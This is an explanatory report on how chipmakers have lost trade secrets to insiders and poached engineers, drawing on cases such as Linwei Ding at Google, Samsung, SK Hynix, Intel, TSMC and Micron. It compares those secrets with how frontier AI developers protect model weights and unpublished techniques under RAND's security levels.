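# Semiconductor trade secret theft and the protection of frontier AI model weights

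## What chipmakers and AI developers keep secret

Semiconductor trade secret theft is the unauthorized taking or use of confidential information about how to design and make computer chips. A trade secret is valuable, nonpublic information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For decades, chipmakers have lost such information to their own employees, rivals that hired their engineers, suppliers and hackers. Court records describe many of the thefts in detail.

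Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, have a much shorter history of this kind. They hold two assets that a thief might want. One is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The other is their algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. The chip cases are an obvious place to look for guidance on protecting both, but some of their lessons may apply to weights, some only to algorithmic secrets, and some to neither.

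### Making a chip

A modern chip has billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, on a piece of silicon. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides chip production into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. According to the OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico*, design accounts for about half of the value added in the supply chain but needs fairly little plant and equipment. Designers decide what the chip must do, plan its architecture and test the design before the chip is made. They depend on specialised software and license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms to save time. A finished design may therefore contain the secrets of several companies.

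Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab and absorbs nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines* describes the cycle that follows. Machines polish the wafer, deposit a layer of material on it and coat that layer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. Lithography then uses light to print a pattern on the film. Etching removes the unwanted material, and an implanter embeds small amounts of other elements to control how the silicon conducts. The fab strips off the film and starts again for the next layer. The total is more than 300 steps per chip, according to STMicroelectronics' *The semiconductor value chain*. Afterwards, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into individual chips, packages them and tests them.

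Few companies design, make and sell their own chips. Those that do, such as the European firm STMicroelectronics, are called integrated manufacturers. "Fabless" firms design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The leading foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, sells no chips under its own name. In 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, using 305 distinct process technologies. Chip plants buy their machines from equipment makers, which usually specialise in one type of machine, and their gases, chemicals and wafers from other suppliers.

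This division of labour matters for security because companies have to share secrets with one another to make chips. A foundry cannot make a chip without its customer's design, and a supplier that tunes a machine inside a fab may learn part of the fab's process.

### What each of them protects

A fabless firm's main secret is its design files, and an equipment maker's is how its machines are built. The main secret of a foundry or an integrated manufacturer is its process recipe, which consists of the ordered steps, settings and materials it uses to make a chip.

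The technology news site TechSpot describes one such recipe, which belonged to Samsung and covered 18-nanometre memory chips. (The figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are generally newer.) Samsung's engineers called the document a Process Recipe Plan. It listed roughly 600 manufacturing steps, with the temperature and pressure for each, which Samsung had spent five years and well over a billion dollars working out. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* also lists gas flow ratios and photoresist settings among the contents. A recipe can cost a great deal to develop and still be short. According to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*, South Korean prosecutors allege that a departing researcher copied all 600 steps by hand onto 12 pages.

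Two further kinds of secret help a manufacturer use a recipe well. The first is yield data. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and yield data record where defects arise and which adjustments fix them. A newcomer with the recipe but without these data would know the right settings but still struggle to work out why half the chips fail. The second is tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers gain from experience and that documents do not fully record. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes software that helps staff turn years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures, which suggests that much of that experience is still unwritten. A rival can gain unwritten knowledge by hiring the engineers who have it, but a thief cannot copy it from a server.

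A patent protects an invention for 20 years, but the owner has to publish the invention first. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cites a Taiwanese newspaper's explanation that TSMC relies mainly on secrecy for this reason. TSMC itself says that it uses patents and trade secrets together. Either way, it has many secrets. Its employees have recorded their innovations in an internal register since 2013, and by 2026 TSMC counted 670,000 entries. Most are presumably minor, since only 3,858, or about 0.6 per cent, had won the company's annual prize for the best ones. But the register gives an idea of how widely a chipmaker's know-how is spread among its staff.

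### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers inside it, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on protecting weights, the research organisation RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and expected further growth. A thief might need to steal less data, because a copy that stores each number in only four bits can still perform decently.

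Weights are attractive to thieves because the expensive parts of building a model, the computing, data and techniques, have already gone into them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is its structure before training begins. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is a weak barrier because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, more people have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

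The defender also has some advantages. Weights are files that exist in only a few settings: training, research, internal use, the public service, and sometimes the servers of another organisation that hosts the model. Most people who use a model never need to read the file. RAND's proposals for its middle level of protection would let only 20 people make copies, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them with a cap on the output. These limits reflect how few people RAND thinks would need such access, but they do not show how many have it at any real company.

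Algorithmic secrets are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 work, calls them "algorithmic insights" and defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training or make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

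Such techniques reduce the computing power that a language model needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, falling to about 35 per cent of its starting level after one year and an eighth after two. This rate reflects progress across the whole field, much of it published, so it does not measure what a thief would gain from any single secret. But it suggests that a developer cut off from two years of new techniques would need around eight times the hardware to keep up.

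Where the weights sit in one file, these techniques are all over the place: in code on laptops, in design documents, in chat messages and slides, and in the memories of the people who worked on them. Their size varies just as much. One secret may be a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, another a trick that takes a few sentences to explain. Value and size seem to have little to do with each other. Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 study pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. (Google's researchers in fact published it.)

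Stolen weights and stolen techniques are also useful in different ways. A thief with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. Using a stolen technique requires computing power, data and capable engineers to train a model, but the technique can be reused for later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every later model. Weights can, however, reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

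### The assets side by side

The table compares the chip secrets with the two AI assets. Its entries are rough, and those on design files and on how long weights stay valuable are inferences that no published estimate supports.

| Asset | Size | Where it is kept | How many people need it | What a thief needs in order to use it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design files | Large; up to billions of transistors | Designer's and foundry's computers | Design teams and some foundry staff | A fab able to make that chip | Probably as long as the product sells |
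| Process recipe | Small; 600 steps on 12 pages in the Samsung case | Fab's systems, partly with suppliers | Process and equipment engineers | A fab, the right machines and materials, skilled engineers | Years, sometimes decades |
| Tacit knowledge | No fixed size | Engineers' heads | Everyone who does the work | The engineers themselves | As long as the process runs |
| Model weights | Terabytes | Servers | Few need the file itself | Computers to run the model, and its architecture | Probably until better models are widely available |
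| Algorithmic secrets | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Code, documents, conversations, memory | From a few researchers to much of the technical staff | Computing power, data and engineers to train a model | Weeks to years |

Process recipes stay valuable the longest. TSMC earned 26 per cent of its wafer revenue in 2025 from nodes older than 7 nanometres, and its large Taiwanese plants still offer a 0.13-micrometre process from the early 2000s. This is evidence that old recipes remain valuable to their owner, though a rival might pay far less for a process that many others have since matched.

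A process recipe seems similar to an algorithmic secret in most respects. Both can be short, both are expensive to discover, and neither is useful to someone without the plant and the people to apply it. Weights have no real counterpart in the chip industry. The nearest is a design file, which is also a large file of finished work, but someone who steals a design still has to find a fab, while someone who steals weights can rent computers to run the model. Cases of hand-copied notes and poached engineers are therefore probably more informative about algorithmic secrets, and cases of bulk copying from servers about weights. Cases where the victim was safe mainly because the thief could not build a fab may not help an AI developer much with either.

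### Grading the attackers

The protection an asset needs depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, defined by the people, time and money committed to a single operation.

| Grade | Who RAND has in mind | People | Time | Budget, up to | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
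| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
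| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each grade includes the abilities of those below it. The top two differ partly in how often states can carry out such operations. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The grades simplify a continuum and are based on expert judgement, including interviews with 32 specialists, so the dollar figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

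RAND numbers its levels of protection to match its categories of attacker. Weight security level 3 (WSL3) is meant to stop an OC3 attacker from taking a model's weights, and insight security level 3 (ISL3) does the same for algorithmic secrets. RAND's 2024 report called the weight levels SL1 to SL5, and the sequel introduced the longer names. RAND is more cautious about level 5, saying only that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 attacks.

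Unlike the other categories, OC3 includes both a ten-person hacking group and a single disgruntled employee. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The budget column is therefore a poor guide to insiders, who have far less money and expertise than the hackers but make up for it with access. A researcher who copies secrets into a notebook can belong in OC3 even if the theft costs no more than the notebook. If a state trained and placed that researcher, which RAND lists among the methods of capable adversaries, the operation may belong in OC4 or above.

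## Employees who copy files

The simplest way to steal a company's secrets, and probably the most common, is to work there, copy documents and leave. This kind of theft usually has five stages. Employees first get lawful access because they need it for their jobs. They collect documents, often including many they do not need for their current task. They convert the documents into a form that the employer's monitoring is likely to miss, such as a photograph, a printout or a PDF of pasted text. They move the copies out of the company. Finally, they use or try to use them in a new job or business.

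Access and collection are hard to spot because reading design documents is part of an engineer's job. Security software therefore tends to monitor removal, and conversion is a way to evade it. Use happens outside the company, where its security staff cannot see it. It is still risky for the thief, because getting a job or an investment out of stolen know-how requires letting someone know that he has it.

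### What Linwei Ding copied

The best-documented example is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. His case concerns both chips and AI. Google trains and runs large AI models on supercomputers that link thousands of AI chips. It designs some of these chips itself, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and buys the more common kind, graphics processing units (GPUs), from another company. Ding wrote software that helped the GPUs run efficiently. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this work gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it supported.

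Ding began copying on 21 May 2022, three years into the job. He copied the contents of internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him evade immediate detection. The likely reason is that a PDF of pasted text is a new file without the original's name, labels or history, so monitoring software has little to recognise it by. He also spread the copying out over many months. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the government's total at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, by the spring of 2023, an average of between three and four documents a day.

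The trial concerned only part of this material, 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a total of more than 2,000 pages, presumably for these documents.

The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs: the specifications of the chip's main components, the design of the chips and the machines that hold them, and the software that manages them. Two concern the machines Google built around GPUs and the software that lets the GPUs communicate. The last two concern Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor, and its software. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters'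 *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

None of the seven categories includes model weights, and Ding could hardly have taken a large model's weights this way. At about 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of text come to roughly 42 megabytes. RAND puts a frontier model's weights in the terabytes, and a single terabyte is more than 20,000 times as much. The files he took fall somewhere between a chipmaker's secrets and an AI developer's. The TPU specifications are chip design documents. The plans for making thousands of chips work together are know-how for training models faster and more cheaply, which is at least close to an algorithmic secret. Although the case is good evidence of how an AI developer loses documents, it is therefore very weak evidence of how one might lose a model.

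Prosecution and defence disagreed about how well Google had protected the documents. According to the indictment, Google restricted the secrets to a subset of employees whose work related to them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice and that some of the information was already public in patents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) also reports their complaint that nobody at Google seemed to understand its system for labelling confidential files. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the subset was enormous or the restrictions covered only a minority of the documents. The jury evidently accepted that Google had met the legal standard, which requires only reasonable measures to protect secrets. But if the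 defence's figure is right, a very large number of Ding's colleagues could have collected much of the same material.

### Two start-ups in China

On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after Ding started uploading files, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), an early-stage Chinese company, began emailing him. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus a bonus and shares. One of Rongshu's aims was to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and from December he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023 Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was the chief technology officer. Ding never told Google about any of this, although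 his contract barred him from outside work directly related to Google's business.

By then he was also setting up his own company. He was chief executive of Shanghai Zhisuan Technology by the end of May 2023. The company proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that distributes work among a supercomputer's chips. The indictment describes Google's own version as the "brain" of its data centres. Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups and trains their founders. In November an affiliate of MiraclePlus agreed to invest in Zhisuan in return for 7 per cent of the company, and four days later Ding presented Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing.

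His pitch relied openly on his employer's technology. That month he circulated a company document that described his team's experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce the platform.

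The role of the stolen documents is less certain. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied files as he raised money, and uploaded more when investors wanted more technical detail. They also said that the documents would have let him skip much of the design work for an AI supercomputer. His lawyers replied that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Both accounts could be true, since Ding may have collected the files for a business that never got far enough to need them. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, seems to have formed a similar impression. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him as writing that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

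### How Google found out

Prosecutors described fairly extensive defences at Google. Guards and cameras watched the campus, and staff needed a badge to enter the buildings. A data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers in and out of the network, and Google also logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Another tool compared where an employee's badge was used with where the employee connected to the network, and alerted the security team if the two did not match. Google automatically restricted network access for employees who travelled to China and certain other countries.

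None of this stopped the uploads of 2022 and 2023. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. This was the first upload Google noticed, either that day or shortly afterwards, and prosecutors did not explain why it had not noticed the earlier ones. On 8 December Ding told a Google investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information he found. He did not disclose the more than 1,000 files in his first account or mention either company.

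Google left Ding's network access in place for another three weeks. During that time he downloaded the trade secrets from the cloud to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. On about 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at the investor conference more than a month earlier. It then cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads he had begun 19 months before.

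Google's investigators also checked security footage from the entrance to his building and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in early December when Ding was in China. The colleague, who Bloomberg Government reported was Ding's former intern, told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office. If Ding was also working online from China on those days, the scans should have set off the tool that compares locations, but the indictment mentions no such alert. Google collected its devices from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the house on 6 January, the day before his flight, and found the files still in his first account the following week.

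Google had the evidence in its own records all along, but it had no good reason to look until the upload on 2 December. Searching Ding's history then would probably have exposed the whole theft before he downloaded the files to his own computer. Instead, Google accepted an explanation and a signature from the person it was investigating. Ding finally gave himself away by using the secrets, or at least advertising them, at an event that Google had no part in.

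### The verdict and the partial acquittal

A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024, on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 the second indictment charged each of the seven categories once as theft of trade secrets and once as economic espionage, for a total of 14 counts. To convict him of espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents. Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The judge refused because the statute has no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. But he also remarked in June 2025 that the claim that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

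The trial took 11 days. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction anywhere on charges of AI-related economic espionage.

That part of the verdict lasted less than seven months. Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial, and the argument that followed was largely about dates. Prosecutors did have evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited national policies in favour of AI. In December he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said his product would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among its intended customers. The Justice Department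 also told the jury that he wanted to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

All of this evidence dates from the last months of 2023, but Ding had finished the charged uploads by April of that year. Chhabria reasoned that the crime was complete once Ding had taken the documents, so Ding had to have intended to benefit a government by then. Inferring that intent from what Ding did in the autumn was "too great a leap", Chhabria said at a hearing in May 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

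Prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could believe Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. They also argued that his December 2023 download was part of the same crime, and that by then he clearly had such plans. Chhabria did not see how moving stolen files from one medium to another could count as stealing them again. He also said that the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. One of Ding's lawyers told the judge that prosecutors could have fixed this problem at trial "with a few sentences". A few sentences seem unlikely to have been enough, given the judge's doubts about whether the download was a theft at all.

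On 29 June Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts, because no rational jury could have found the required intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that he planned to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

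Chhabria found only that prosecutors had not shown Ding was thinking of the Chinese state when he took the files. He did not rule out that the state would have benefited from Zhisuan, and an AI supercomputer built for state customers would presumably have been useful to them.

### Sentence and sanctions

Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term and about the same restitution, but a fine of $25,000.

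Other US courts have treated similar thefts differently. The Justice Department announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and pleaded guilty to one count. The files concerned sensors that detect missile launches, which may account for much of the difference. At the lenient end, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona was sentenced to time served after admitting to a conspiracy to steal semiconductor design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

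Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law aimed at foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them. One is Ding's company, Zhisuan, and the other four are investment and management entities that share the Chinese name of MiraclePlus.

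The sanctions are severe for a firm with American business. According to the Treasury's entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), they block all the fund's property, prohibit all transactions with it apart from the import of goods, and restrict loans from US banks. The government had first used the law eight months earlier, against a Russian national and two companies accused of brokering stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Beijing strongly opposed the October sanctions, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

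The sanctions applied to people who had not been prosecuted. The indictment charged only Ding and did not allege that MiraclePlus knew his files were stolen. An investor who backs a founder because of what the founder learned at a rival now runs some risk of losing access to the American financial system. That risk might deter investors more than a one-year prison sentence deters engineers, although it is too early to tell.

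### SK Hynix, Intel and ASML

Unlike Ding, who used a laptop and a cloud account, an employee of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix copied documents by printing or photographing them, against company rules. He worked at the company's office in China and had downloaded the documents from an internal server. They described how to make CMOS image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras and laptops. In 2022 he leaked the information to a Chinese company, partly by putting some of it in his résumé. The Seoul High Court upheld his sentence of 18 months in prison in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (2026), which cites the South Korean news agency Yonhap. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that the employers he approached included HiSilicon, the chip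 unit of the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

Photographing a screen or a page leaves no trace on the company's network, so software that monitors uploads will not detect it. Such software would also miss copying by hand, which is how the Samsung researcher allegedly took a recipe. The company has its best chance of detecting the theft earlier, when the employee downloads the document from the server. SK Hynix recovered most of what its employee took, but anyone who read the résumé still knows what was in it.

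Departing employees have stolen files from Intel several times. In 2008 an engineer downloaded confidential documents about Intel's processors during his last days on the payroll, when he had already started work at its rival AMD. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and went to prison for three years. AMD had not asked for the documents and did not know he had them. Another engineer took thousands of Intel files with him to Microsoft in 2020 and used them when negotiating processor purchases with Intel. He also pleaded guilty, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to probation and a fine.

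In a 2025 lawsuit, Intel accused a software engineer it was laying off of taking about 18,000 files. Intel says its security software blocked his first attempt to copy files to an external drive, but he succeeded a few days later with a different storage device. If that is accurate, Intel made a mistake similar to Google's. A blocked transfer by someone in his last weeks at a company is a strong warning, but it is useful only if somebody acts on it before he tries again.

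In the Dutch case, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer in July 2025 to three years in prison for passing technical files to Russia. He had worked for ASML, which makes lithography machines, and for the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The court convicted him of breaking the European sanctions that forbid such help. Under sanctions law it matters where the information goes, and prosecutors do not have to show that an intelligence service asked for it. They therefore avoid the problem that undid the espionage charges against Ding.

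### Motives and the role of governments

The most common motive in these cases is a new job. The SK Hynix employee and the two Intel engineers who left for AMD and Microsoft copied files for this reason. Ding probably began copying files for the same reason, since he was looking for work in China from May 2022, and he started his own company later. None of these people appears to have sold documents for cash. They wanted to strengthen a job application, get started faster in a new post, or have a product to show investors. Engineers whom rivals recruit in groups also seek to advance their careers, but in these cases the employee seems to have taken the initiative.

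Of the employees who stole from Google, SK Hynix, Intel and ASML, the ASML engineer is the only one a government may have directed, and his conviction did not depend on whether it had. Ding, who worked at Google, is the only other one with a documented link to a state, which consisted of a grant application and a list of customers he hoped to win.

Court cases are a biased sample, though, because they include only thieves who were caught, several of whom were careless. Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems at a public event, and the SK Hynix employee put trade secrets in a job application. An employee trained by an intelligence service would presumably do neither. A government that discovered such a person might also prefer to watch or quietly expel him rather than explain in open court how it found him. The true share of state-directed insiders is therefore probably higher than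 in these cases, by an unknown amount.

A state can benefit from a theft it did not order. China's talent programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring expertise home from abroad, and Ding learned from its AI policies what kind of company would find customers and investors. These incentives attract people with valuable knowledge without anyone recruiting them as spies, and some of those people will bring documents. This makes thieves harder for employers to identify in advance. A background check for ties to foreign intelligence would have found nothing on Ding in 2019, and probably nothing in 2023 either. A check for whether he was running another company might have exposed him by autumn 2023, when he was presenting himself to investors as its chief executive.

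## Engineers hired away by rivals

Sometimes the rival approaches the people who developed the technology it wants and offers them jobs. This is usually legal. Recruits remember how their old employer solved its problems, and they know which of their former colleagues are worth hiring next. Some also bring files, and crimes tend to begin at that point.

### Skill and secrets

Engineers may generally use their skill and experience in a new job, but not a former employer's trade secrets. Nobody can separate the two cleanly. Suppose an engineer has spent years finding out why memory chips fail at one stage of production. At her next company, she will look for faults where she has found them before and skip remedies she has seen fail. Some of that draws on ordinary competence and some on her old employer's yield data, and she may not know which is which. Her knowledge of failed remedies is particularly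 hard to police, because a remedy the new employer never tries leaves no trace.

Copied files make a theft much easier to prove, so the cases that reach a verdict are probably unrepresentative. Most know-how that moves between companies presumably moves in people's heads and never leads to a lawsuit. One exception is TSMC's dispute with Liang Mong-song, in which TSMC won a court order mainly on circumstantial evidence.

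### Liang Mong-song's move to Samsung

Liang worked at TSMC for 17 years and was an inventor on its patents for FinFET, a transistor design that leading chipmakers adopted in the 2010s. He resigned in 2009, after TSMC gave someone else a promotion he had expected and moved him to a project he considered second-rate. In *The Liang Mong-song Story*, the journalist Chen (2015) uses the courts' written verdicts to reconstruct what happened next.

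TSMC had held back half of the shares it awarded Liang as bonuses, and he would lose them if he worked for a competitor within two years of leaving. Liang said he was going to teach at a Taiwanese university. Six months later he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which is part of the Samsung group. In May 2010 TSMC warned him that he might forfeit the shares. He promised that he "will not join Samsung now or in the future", and TSMC's executives believed him. They paid him more than NT$100 million (over $3 million) for the shares, in three instalments. In July 2011, two months after the last payment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI division, which was competing with TSMC to make Apple's processors. His non-compete agreement had expired in February.

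TSMC sued later that year, claiming that Liang had been helping Samsung since 2009. A Korean law firm working for TSMC discovered that he had actually taught at Samsung's corporate university, inside a factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. Travel records showed that he had spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea, although his course took up only three hours a week.

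TSMC also commissioned experts to compare several generations of chips under electron microscopes. Samsung had originally got its technology from IBM, and its 65-nanometre chips resembled IBM's. Its next three generations looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts listed seven parts of the manufacturing process that were nearly identical at the two companies. One component of the transistor was diamond-shaped in both companies' 28-nanometre chips but U-shaped in IBM's.

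This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Samsung's experts could also have seen these structures under a microscope, and studying a competitor's product is generally legal. But seeing a finished structure is not enough to know how to manufacture it, and an executive at a large chip design company told Chen that Samsung could not have caught up so quickly without know-how from TSMC.

The first court forbade Liang to disclose TSMC's secrets, or information about its research staff that might help Samsung recruit them. It refused to bar him from the job because his non-compete had expired. In May 2014 the appeal judges barred him from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld their order. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's summary, calls it the first such ban on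 an executive whose non-compete had already expired. The judges imposed the ban to prevent the leaks they feared, and it did not require Liang or Samsung to compensate TSMC for anything Samsung had already learned.

It also came almost three years after Liang had started the job. Samsung began mass-producing chips with its version of FinFET in December 2014, at least six months ahead of TSMC, so by the time Liang had to stop, he had probably done most of what Samsung hired him for. TSMC did not sue Samsung itself, and its general counsel told Chen that suing such a large company could have unintended consequences. Liang later moved to the Chinese foundry SMIC. In *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, Lien and Shen expected him to help introduce FinFET there, for a third employer.

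### From Micron to UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Micron is the only American manufacturer of DRAM, the memory in which computers keep the data they are working on. China's government had made DRAM a national priority, and in February 2016 it set up a company, Fujian Jinhua, solely to design and produce DRAM. Jinhua turned to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, for the technology, although UMC did not make DRAM either.

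Stephen Chen, the president of a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC almost immediately. As a senior vice president there, he negotiated an agreement under which Jinhua would pay UMC to develop DRAM technology for both companies. He recruited several of his former subordinates from Micron, including engineers J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*, the 2018 indictment alleged that Wang had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before he left Micron and stored them on USB drives or in a personal cloud account.

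UMC later admitted much of what happened next, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* sets out the admitted facts. UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. Stephen Chen then approved two off-network laptops so that employees could open Micron's files without the IT department noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules (limits a chip layout must respect, such as minimum widths and spacings) for the new memory. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. That same month, Stephen Chen became president of Jinhua.

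UMC's security staff detected the stolen files, though Micron seems not to have noticed them leaving. But the staff worked for a company whose senior vice president needed those files for his project. A company's promise to keep rivals' secrets out is therefore reliable only if the company is willing to let its security staff overrule the person who did the hiring.

The courts disagreed widely about how serious this was. In June 2020, a court in Taichung sentenced Ho to five and a half years in prison, Wang to four and a half, and another UMC employee, Rong, to six and a half. It also fined UMC NT$100 million (about $3.4 million). UMC insisted that 300 of its engineers had developed the process from the company's own technology over more than two years, as TIPLO's *Taiwan's UMC faces TWD100 million fine in trade secret theft case* (2020) reports. Later that year, UMC pleaded guilty in the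 United States to one count of trade secret theft, accepted a $60 million fine, then the second largest in a US criminal trade secret case, and agreed to help prosecutors pursue Jinhua. In exchange, prosecutors dropped their other charges against UMC.

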